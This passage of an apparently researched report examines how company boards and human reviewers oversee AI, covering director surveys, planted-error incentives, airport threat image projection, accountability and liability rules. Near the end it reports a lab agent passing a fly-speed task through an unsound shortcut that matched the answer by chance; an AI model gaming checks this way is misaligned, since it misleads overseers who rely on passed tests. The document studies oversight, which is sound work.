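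In practice, responsibility for AI is often shared. The consultancy Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and senior executives in late 2025 for *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), and asked which executives were accountable for the success of their company's AI programme, which is not the same as its safety. The chief executive was accountable in 63% of companies, the head of information or technology in 41%, the head of operations in 35% and the head of finance in 33%. These figures add up to 172%, so the average company holds nearly two executives accountable.

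### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

A radiologist can open the scan, while a director sees a page that management wrote from figures the radiologists gave to the head of radiology. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describes limited time and information as basic constraints on every board. If a board spends 20 minutes on AI at each of six meetings a year, and the company runs 50 AI systems, each system gets 2.4 minutes a year.

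Much of what directors know about AI in general also comes from management. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff in March and April 2026 for *Board use of AI* (2026). Of the respondents at public companies, 77% mentioned briefings from management as a way their boards had tried to improve their grasp of AI in the previous six months, and only 26% mentioned presentations by outside experts.

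Honest reports can mislead a board too. McKinsey recommends that directors see override rates, which measure how often people overrule the AI. Suppose the hospital company processes 100,000 scans a year and reports the number of corrections to its board:

| | This year | Next year, if the tool improves | Next year, if radiologists start skimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool's errors | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
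| Share the radiologists catch | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| Corrections reported to the board | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 20 | 920 |

The board would see corrections fall by 90% whether the radiologists were skimming or the tool had improved. To find out which, it would need someone independent to re-read a random sample of scans. In 1,000 scans, that person should find about nine errors if the radiologists are skimming, and probably none if the tool has improved.

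Only about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics, according to McKinsey. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), a summary of its latest survey of directors, 82% saw room to improve the materials their boards receive.

### Is AI on the agenda?

Almost all the figures on boards and AI come from organisations that sell something to boards. Deloitte, PwC, Protiviti and McKinsey sell advice, and the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, educates directors. They have reason to report that boards are interested in AI but not yet good at governing it. The numbers may still be right, but none of these surveys is academic, and directors who care about AI are probably more likely to answer.

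Deloitte provides the best comparison over time because it asked similar questions twice. It surveyed 468 directors and executives in mid-2024, and its *Governance of AI* reports a second round with 695 in early 2025. About 85% of respondents in each round were board members. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked American boards which activities on a list they had performed.

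| Survey | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte, May–July 2024 | AI not on the board's agenda | 45% |
| Deloitte, January–February 2025 | AI not on the board's agenda | 31% |
| Deloitte, May–July 2024 | AI discussed at every meeting | 14% |
| Deloitte, January–February 2025 | AI discussed at every meeting | 17% |
| NACD, 2025 | Board has set aside agenda time for a full discussion of AI | 62% |
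| Protiviti, October–December 2025 | AI a regular topic at every meeting | 26% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is too large to be sampling error, though different people answered each time. The rise from 14% to 17% could easily be chance. Protiviti's 26% may reflect a further rise, or just a different set of companies and different answer options. In the same survey, 41% said their board discussed AI twice a year, rarely, or only when management brought it up.

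NACD's 62% sounds much higher because its question was much less demanding. A board that had discussed AI once could say yes. In its press release, NACD (2025) still called AI "a routine topic for over 60% of boards", more than double the figure for 2023. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) has a similar problem, because it compares the 62% who set aside agenda time for AI in 2025 with the 23% who said in 2023 that AI featured regularly in board conversations. Attention has very probably grown, but perhaps not nearly threefold.

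Boards can also discuss AI without overseeing it. Of the 146 people who answered NACD's question, 36% said their board had adopted a framework for governing AI, and 23% said it had commissioned an audit of where the company was using AI. Only 6%, or nine people, said it had established metrics for management to report. When Protiviti asked which AI topics boards should cover over the next year, respondents most often ranked the place of AI in business strategy first. Just 8% of those whose companies were getting high returns from AI ranked a governance framework first, compared with 15% of those whose companies were getting low returns. Boards may be spending much of the new agenda time on how to use more AI.

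### How much directors think they know

In Deloitte's second survey, 66% of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% the year before. Respondents rated the board as a whole, and one in six was an executive, so this is not quite a self-assessment by directors. The survey is also almost two years old, and AI has improved quickly since then, so a board that has learned a good deal may still understand a smaller share of what its company's AI does.

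The 66% figure is widely repeated. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) credits it to a McKinsey survey. McKinsey's own article attributes it to "a global survey of directors", and both the figure and the accompanying claim that AI is missing from nearly a third of agendas match Deloitte's results exactly. Treating these as separate findings would mean counting one survey two or three times.

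A more recent survey, PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), asked directors to choose up to three skills that their board as a whole needed to strengthen. Of the 594 American directors who answered, 71% chose AI, more than twice as many as chose any other skill. A director on a fairly knowledgeable board might also choose AI, because it is changing faster than accounting, so the result doesn't show that 71% of boards are ignorant of it. Jaeger's *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (2026) likewise reports that boards expect their biggest challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology.

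Boards have been slow to recruit people who already know about AI. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors rated fit with the board's culture as very important in a new member, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of directors at large American companies with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. These figures understate directors' knowledge, since some may understand AI without their company disclosing it. But the share with disclosed technology expertise of any kind rose from 20% to 51% over the same years, so companies do disclose such expertise when they can.

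### Which committee is responsible

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, such as the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Each committee's charter sets out its duties. If no charter mentions AI, every director may assume that someone else is looking into it.

Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of the boards of America's 100 largest companies have delegated AI oversight to a specific committee. This is less common elsewhere. In Protiviti's survey, which covered many smaller companies, 52% handled AI as a full board, 27% divided it among all their standing committees, and at most 13% gave it mainly to one committee. In NACD's survey, 27% had written AI into committee charters, and 6% had set up a dedicated technology committee to oversee it. According to PwC, 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from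 15% in 2021.

A single committee may not oversee AI better than the full board. AI affects hiring, accounts and safety, and a board that leaves AI to four specialists may leave its other members knowing less. But a full board that spends two hours a year on the subject is unlikely to go through incident reports.

### Directors who use AI to read board papers

Directors receive long packs of papers before each meeting, and AI can summarise them. In *Bots in the boardroom*, Birchall (2026) reports that boards also use AI to rehearse meetings and to find ways to challenge management, often without a formal policy.

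Nobody has a firm figure for how many directors use AI to summarise board papers. PwC's 2025 survey asked 556 directors how their board was using AI in its oversight role. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that 35% described some use, which included keeping up with trends and comparing their practices with other boards'. The figure for 2026 is 40%, a rise small enough to be chance. In a sponsored Fortune article, OnBoard, a company that sells software to boards, reports that 54% of directors who use AI summarise board papers with it, and that most of them use consumer tools. If the 54% applied to PwC's 40%, a little over a fifth of directors would be summarising board papers with AI.

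In Deloitte's 2026 survey of staff who support boards, 71% of the 73 public-company respondents who answered were unsure whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months. About half (51%) said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI, and only 8% expected directors to review AI output or check it against its sources.

Jørgensen, who works for a firm that serves boards, argues that AI could reduce executives' information advantage over directors. A director could ask a model to compare this quarter's safety figures with the last eight, or to list what a paper fails to explain, in minutes instead of an evening. This would help, but a summary of management's papers can't include what management omitted, and it may also drop an awkward paragraph that the papers contained. A director who reads only the summary is in the same position as the hiring managers who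 rarely went back to the interview transcripts. In PwC's 2026 survey, 35% of directors chose overreliance on AI and weakened human judgement as one of their top three concerns about AI.

### When outside directors monitor well

Financial economists have studied for decades what makes outside directors effective. None of the studies below is about AI, but they are based on what happened to companies rather than on directors' opinions.

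The effect of outside directors is hard to measure because companies choose their own directors. A firm in trouble might appoint more outsiders, who would then appear to have caused the trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying a change in American rules. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, listed companies were required to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. The researchers compared how performance changed at companies that already complied and at those that had to add outsiders.

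On average, adding outsiders to a board made little difference to the company's performance. Performance improved where it was easy for outsiders to learn about the company and got worse where it was hard. The researchers treated a company as easier to learn about if many stock analysts followed it and their forecasts were similar and accurate.

This result suggests that if AI makes a company harder for outsiders to understand, its outside directors will add less and may do harm. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured how predictable a company's earnings were, not how complicated its technology was. The study also didn't measure effort, so the outside directors of opaque companies may have stayed engaged and worked hard but known too little.

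Directors also need time to oversee a company well. In *Distracted Directors* (2014), Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel studied people who sat on more than one board. When a fellow director or a chief executive died at one company, the remaining directors had more committee work there, and share prices fell at the other companies where they served. The death had nothing to do with those other companies, so the most likely explanation is that investors expected weaker oversight there.

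Masulis and Zhang (2019), in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?*, looked at a wider range of outside events that distract directors, such as illness or upheaval at their main employer. About a fifth of independent directors were seriously distracted in a typical year. They attended fewer board meetings and were more likely to resign, and companies with more distracted directors lost value and made worse acquisitions. Disengagement and exit do therefore happen on boards, and can happen together, though here the cause was competition for directors' time. AI could have a similar effect if it adds to a board's work without giving directors more time to do it, but so could any other demanding new subject.

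In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) examined independent directors' surprise departures, those that ordinary retirement would not explain. After these departures, companies had worse results and were more likely to correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits or suffer a collapse in their share price.

Losing a good director might have caused these problems, or the director might have seen them coming and left. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at directors who died, because they hadn't chosen when to leave. If losing a director caused the problems, the same problems should have followed deaths. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they expected bad news.

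A director who leaves ahead of trouble has understood something about the company, which is nearly the opposite of leaving because its AI has become incomprehensible. If directors did start resigning from companies with risky AI, those who understood the AI best might be the ones to go, and the board would lose the people most able to object.

### Are directors withdrawing?

AI has moved onto more board agendas as it has become more capable, and the surveys give no evidence that directors are giving up on it because it is beyond them. Directors say they want to spend more time on AI, and in PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) they named it more often than any other area. In Deloitte's second survey, 59% of respondents said members of their board were trying to learn about AI on their own initiative.

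Boards also discuss AI more often at companies where it matters more to the business. In Protiviti's survey, 63% of companies that reported high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those that reported low returns. The figure was 55% for technology, media and telecommunications companies and 26% overall. If powerful AI made directors less involved, we might expect the opposite. This is only a rough test, because returns don't measure how far the AI outperforms people, and directors of technology companies probably already understand AI better.

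Directors' ratings of each other are the closest thing to a measure of disengagement. PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025) found that a record 55% of directors thought at least one colleague should be replaced, and that a lack of meaningful contribution was among the main reasons. The figure was 55% again in 2026, after a year in which AI advanced very quickly, but among directors who wanted someone replaced, the share citing insufficient expertise rose from 21% to 39%. AI could well explain that rise, though PwC didn't ask which expertise was missing, and a director who knows too little hasn't necessarily stopped trying.

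None of this rules out withdrawal. A director who has stopped following the AI papers can still sit through the discussion, and would count as attentive in all of these surveys. Directors who have resigned from a board no longer answer surveys about it. People may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they have given up on part of their job.

Records of resignations would not settle it either. American listed companies must announce when a director leaves, and explain the circumstances if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company. Someone who left because they could no longer follow the technology would have no disagreement to report. Researchers could still compare departures at companies that adopted AI heavily with those at similar companies that did not, and check whether directors with little technical background left sooner. They would have to allow for the distraction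 that Masulis and Zhang measured, since a large AI programme takes up more of a director's time even if the director understands it.

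## Planted errors, rewards and other ways to keep reviewers checking

A board can require people to check an AI's output, but the reviewers may still skim it. Employers can get more careful work from them in several ways without changing the task itself. One way, which economists have analysed in detail, is to plant errors and pay reviewers for finding them.

### Paying for planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that an employer puts among real items to test and reward checking. Yin and colleagues call an item with a planted error a sentinel task, and propose using such tasks as the solution to incentive collapse. For each item, the software replaces the AI's output with a wrong one at random, with probability r. The employer knows the right answer to these items and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one they correct. Because the reviewer can't tell which items carry a planted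 error, they have to check every item.

In the simple model, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share e of errors at a cost of e²/2. The average bonus is then rbe per item, and the reviewer does best to choose

e = rb

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this formula, so effort stays the same however accurate the AI becomes.

Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of items and pays 16 for each one caught. The reviewer's effort is then 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per item. If the employer paid for correct outputs instead, and the AI's error rate were 1%, it would have to pay 80 per correct output to get the same effort.

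| AI error rate | Average bonus per item | Real errors caught per 1,000 items | Bonus paid per real error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.64 | 76 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 7.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 842 |

Catching each real error still costs ten times as much when errors become ten times rarer, because the reviewer reads just as many items to find a tenth as many errors. That is much less than the hundredfold increase when reviewers are paid for correct outputs. But once the AI errs only once in 1,000 items, checking at this level is worth paying for only if an error does at least 842 in damage.

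Only the product of r and b affects effort, so the employer could plant errors in 1% of items and pay 80 for each. The average bonus would be the same, but the reviewer's income would vary more. Someone who reviews 200 items a day would see no planted errors on about 13% of days.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on a survey of American voters and on data about proteins. They measured how much an employer would have to spend on checked labels to estimate a quantity with a given precision. Planting errors cut this cost by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins, compared with methods that planted none. But the researchers simulated the reviewers and programmed them to choose their effort by the formula, so these savings assume that the theory is right. In a further test, the scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded to the bonus only 25 to 75%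 as strongly as the employer expected.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have been planting errors for decades to test and motivate baggage screeners. The idea is older than that, and Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing its use with radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

The airport version is called threat image projection. An X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners therefore get regular feedback, which most reviewers of AI output lack.

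Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

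Planted images therefore measure something real, but they overstate the screeners' performance. The average score on them rose to around 90% over the four years, compared with 79% for real objects.

The study had no comparison group working without planted images, so it doesn't show whether planting them makes screeners more vigilant. In *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection*, Wang, Megherbi and Breckon call the technique highly effective at this, but their paper is about how to generate the images.

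*Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports an experiment in which screeners worked a simulated 60-minute shift. When the researchers varied how often threats appeared, screeners changed how much evidence they needed before reporting one, which matches the usual finding about rare targets. This suggests that planted errors would make reviewers readier to object to both faulty and sound outputs. The experiment offers little support for regular breaks, another common remedy. Screeners who took ten-minute breaks felt less distressed, but they detected threats no better than those who worked straight through, and neither group got worse over the hour.

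### What can go wrong with planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted items. In Yin and colleagues' model, effort on an item depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be planted. If reviewers can partly tell planted items from ordinary ones, and put the chance that an ordinary item is planted at 4% instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can tell at a glance, they will check the planted items and ignore the rest.

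An employer can reduce this risk by reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look genuine, but there are fewer of them when the AI is better. The employer can also create as many errors as it wants by altering correct outputs, though these may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. Yin and colleagues argue that the lack of resemblance matters less when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading. A reviewer has to read a page closely to discover that it contains a planted error, and by then they have already checked the page.

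Familiarity with the planted images is harder to avoid. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every object from four angles, and it replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, so anyone who stayed for long must have seen the same objects repeatedly. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill and how much from recognising old images.

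Planted errors can also be too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images, 600 of which contained planted threats. In about one in six of these, the object lay at an unnatural angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The effect on scores was small. Without these flaws, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

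The choice of bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the uncluttered bags, detection was about ten percentage points lower, and a terrorist would presumably pick a cluttered bag. If an employer plants wrong dates while the AI's own mistakes are flawed assumptions, it could overrate its reviewers even if the planted errors are perfectly disguised. Good planted errors also get harder to make as the material becomes more complex. Wang and colleagues describe this problem for new scanners that produce three-dimensional images. In a long report, a single altered figure may contradict the rest of the text.

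A planted error can also reach users. Suppose a reviewer who catches 80% of all errors checks 1,000 items, 50 of which contain planted errors. The reviewer would miss ten planted errors. If the AI errs once in 1,000 items, the reviewer would miss only about 0.2 of the AI's own errors on average. The software is supposed to restore the correct output in all ten cases, but if it failed once in every 50 cases, the scheme would double the number of errors that reach users. The risk is greatest when the AI acts directly, unless the planted action is only text on a screen, as it was in Anthropic's test.

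Another problem is that reviewers in Yin and colleagues' model never change a correct output. Real reviewers sometimes do, and a bonus for finding errors gives them more reason to. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer with an effort of 0.8 corrects fewer than one real error per 1,000 items, so wrongly changing one correct output among them would cancel the benefit. An employer could counter this by including outputs it knows are correct and paying reviewers to leave them unchanged. Some airport systems already measure false alarms in a similar way, by showing screeners stored images of harmless bags.

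Reviewers may also come to think that every error is a test. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners sometimes wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a reviewer who questions a paragraph and learns that it contains no planted error might drop the objection, even though any error there would be real and need attention.

Finally, planted errors can damage trust between reviewers and their employer. Mitchell and colleagues, who call them canaries, warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to aim for a high score instead of overseeing the system well.

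Scores on planted images are also too imprecise for some of their uses, such as rewarding or penalising screeners, as some airports do. For decisions that affect individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. By the last six months of their study, reaching that level took 324 planted images per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

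### Giving the task back

Another way to keep people attentive is to have them do the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. The set-up resembled the 1993 experiment on complacency, with three half-hour sessions in which an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring the automation poorly did so. Both methods improved monitoring.

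This is encouraging, since telling people to be careful has done little in other experiments. But the test lasted 90 minutes, and watching engine gauges takes little expertise. The test doesn't show how often a radiologist would need to read scans unaided to stay alert for years.

Handing work back to people also leads to more errors when the machine is better at it. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist read 50 of every 1,000 scans alone. If the radiologist is right on 95% of scans and an AI tool on 99%, the hospital should expect two more errors than if the tool had read those 50. It could avoid most of these extra errors by running the tool afterwards and rechecking any scans on which the two disagree.

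Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, retraining or a period of unassisted work. That would combine the two remedies, much as in the 1996 experiment, where people whose monitoring had slipped got the task back.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to protect against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that forcing people to think when they make a decision can reduce overreliance on AI, though Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that do this.

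Recent experiments with language models suggest that having people answer before they consult the model is not enough. Recchia and colleagues' participants guessed before they questioned the model and still did worse than the model alone. Anthropic's policy analysts often dropped a position they had already taken when the agent disagreed.

The method is also slow. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to work out an answer and two minutes to check one would lose most of the time the AI was meant to save. Employers might reasonably use the method for a sample of items or for the most important ones.

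A cheaper option for employers is to make it easier to object. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which some participants who flagged an error in an AI's suggestion also had to type in the correct value. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag the error. Staff in the Polish job centres faced a similar obstacle because they had to justify their decisions only when they corrected the system. In the experiment, people's attitudes mattered even more than the extra typing, and participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably. Employers might therefore benefit from choosing sceptical reviewers, though such reviewers may also reject more correct suggestions.

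### Holding reviewers accountable

Psychologists have tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias since the 1990s, with mixed results. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that accountability helped people who saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which making people accountable improved their performance. The benefit came from accountability for accuracy or for overall performance.

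The automated aids made frequent errors in at least some of this research. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, which gave students many errors to catch, so the study is weak evidence about reviewers whose AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

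Professionals have been harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more careful, whichever group they were in. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be both more careful and more likely to report feeling accountable.

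Just reminding people of their responsibility seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing that the final decision belonged to the user did not help. Showing users separate ratings of each candidate on several factors, instead of one overall score, gave them something to check and did help.

These results make sense if accountability works like a penalty for missed errors, which loses its effect as the AI improves. An employer could avoid this by asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including approvals. The chance of having to explain an approval doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so reviewers would still have an incentive to check, as they do with planted errors. But they would only need to show that they had checked, and some would learn to give good explanations without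 checking.

Productivity targets can undo any of these incentives, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny. If a target makes careful checking twice as burdensome for the reviewer, effort under the scheme with 5% planted errors and a bonus of 16 falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Adding a second reviewer

For actions with serious consequences, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a second person should also review the AI's work. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, two together should catch 96%.

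But reviewers who know that someone else is checking have less reason to be careful. Suppose a missed error costs each reviewer something only if both of them miss it. If a reviewer working alone would choose an effort of 0.8, then with a partner each will choose

e = 0.8 × (1 − the other's effort)

Both reviewers settle at about 0.44. Together they catch 69% of errors, which is less than one reviewer would catch alone. To get the full benefit, the employer would have to reward each person separately, for example by planting errors that only one of them sees.

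People can also share blind spots, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Even two different kinds of check can share blind spots, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did with dangerous commands.

### What liability law could change

If an AI's mistake harms someone, the law can make the user pay, or the manufacturer, or both. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how this choice affects the user's effort and the quality of the AI. In the model, the user decides whether to act on the AI's prediction without directly checking it. For example, the AI predicts that a patient is ill, and the doctor works out whether treatment would help such a patient. If the doctor finds that it wouldn't, they withhold treatment, which also prevents harm when the AI is wrong.

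With the same quadratic cost of effort as before, the user's best effort is

e = s × p̂ × D

where s is the share of the damage that the user has to pay, p̂ is the error rate the user believes the AI has, and D is the damage that careful judgement could prevent. Making users pay a larger share therefore increases their effort, while confidence in the AI reduces it.

If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them pay for all the damage. They then put in the right amount of effort. They are also willing to pay more for an AI that leaves them with less damage to pay for, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve it. Users still put in less effort as the AI gets better, but in this model they should, because there is less harm left to prevent.

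Users who overestimate the AI's accuracy put in too little effort, and even a small misjudgement reduces effort a lot when the AI is very accurate. A user who thinks a 99% accurate AI is 99.5% accurate will put in half the effort they should. The same half-point overestimate of a 90% accurate AI reduces effort by only 5%.

Making the manufacturer pay part of the damage can then help, even though it directly weakens the user's incentive to make an effort. In some cases, users overestimate the value of each improvement, and the manufacturer profits by making the AI more accurate than the benefits justify. Liability discourages this, and users try harder when the AI is less accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana show that liability can raise or lower users' effort overall. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't settle which effect would be larger in practice.

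A court might instead punish only careless users, but in the model, a court can't observe how carefully they thought. The model also assumes that everyone can afford to pay. Few individual reviewers could pay for a disaster, and employers usually cover damages for mistakes at work. Liability would therefore affect most reviewers indirectly, by giving their employers a reason to pay for planted errors or second reviews.

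The European Union updated its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to include software. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in February 2025.

### Errors the reviewer cannot recognise

Bonuses, accountability and liability restore only a reviewer's effort. Suppose a reviewer working at full effort would recognise every planted error but just 10% of the AI's own, because the AI knows the subject much better. The bonus scheme still produces an effort of 0.8, so the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and 8% of the real ones, but the employer sees only the 80%. Adding a second reviewer with the same training and the same bonus would raise the share of real errors caught to 9.6%.

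Planting the AI's own past mistakes does not solve this, because only mistakes that somebody recognised can be planted. More effort does not solve it either. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers who spent hours on research were still no more accurate than the AI.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer helps only if they can work out a good answer themselves. Periodically doing the task without the AI might preserve a skill they already have, and feedback on planted errors can teach people to spot more errors of the same type. Neither method can supply knowledge that nobody in the organisation has.

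Planted errors can at least help show why reviewers miss mistakes. If reviewers keep missing one type of planted error even when the bonus for catching it is large, they probably can't recognise it, and paying them more would waste money.

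## Redesigning the role, or taking people out of it

Some of an AI's errors are too hard for reviewers to catch, however much the employer pays them. The employer then has to change the job itself, and people who study oversight disagree about how. Some would keep people checking the AI's work but give them better tools and working conditions. Others would have a machine do the first check while people make fewer and larger decisions, such as setting limits and auditing results. The most radical proposal is to take people out of routine decisions altogether.

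*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual terms for these arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision gives the most control, but people start rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to consider. Someone who reviews overall performance can oversee far more decisions, but discovers harm to individuals late.

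### Better support for people in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They argue that developers now tell users to check the output but give them almost no way to do it well.

One set of proposals would have developers specify what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement. The agent would batch related actions so the user could see the whole change. Before a serious action, the software might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or ask what evidence would change the user's mind. If answering such a question takes 30 seconds, asking it at each of 200 prompts a day would add 100 minutes, while asking it only before the ten most serious actions would add five minutes.

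Employers would also measure how well people are checking. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But a reviewer may get faster by learning the job. Steady review times don't show that reviewers are still catching errors either, since people searching for rare targets have missed more of them without searching any faster. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them is a more direct measure.

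To preserve expertise, Mitchell and colleagues would have overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Catalini and colleagues' equation for experience gives a rough idea of how much practice this would take. With the same assumptions as before, an expert who never practises keeps 37% of their experience after ten years. One who works unaided for one day a week keeps 57%, and one who does so half the time keeps 76%. A day a week therefore slows the loss considerably, at the price of a fifth of the working week, but does not stop it. (These figures ignore anything people learn from reviewing.)

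Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while the rest of the plan is running. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that this can help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or discourage independent thought, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of long sessions.

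The capability gap is harder to address. Breaks and better screens can help a tired expert, but they don't help a reviewer who can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one. Mitchell and colleagues would assign oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the AI's output, but that works only while such people exist.

Better support also costs money. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) simulated complex tasks and found that combining people and machines can produce the most economic value, but only if the people improve the work. If the improvement is too small to cover the cost, the combination can be worth less than either one alone. The simulations don't show how often this happens.

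### Fewer and larger decisions

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) that adding a person to a workflow is not enough to make it accountable. They divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing the result. Steering includes deciding which files the agent can reach, how much computing time it can use and which actions need approval.

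They consider all three practices necessary. An employer could still shift most of people's effort to steering and auditing, replacing hundreds of small approvals with a few decisions that people care about. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they stay more attentive when the choices are larger.

The largest choice is whether to use an AI system at all. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes researcher Ben Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", which would require an institution to justify its use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

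Passi and Singh studied what auditing and monitoring involve in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work. In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With a different group of flies, the shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

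Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, he could tell without reading the agent's code that something had gone wrong.

The plot doesn't reveal every error, though. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate in the plot and the code runs normally, but each label describes the wrong moment. A person can oversee work like this without redoing it, but only if they know the subject well enough to choose checks that would expose the likely mistakes.

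Steering also takes expertise. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, which left it to choose more of the method itself. Detailed instructions made it more expensive to run, and the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside the laboratory, a user who has to spell out every step in advance has already done much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

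Auditing can be just as laborious. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the easternmost and westernmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it.

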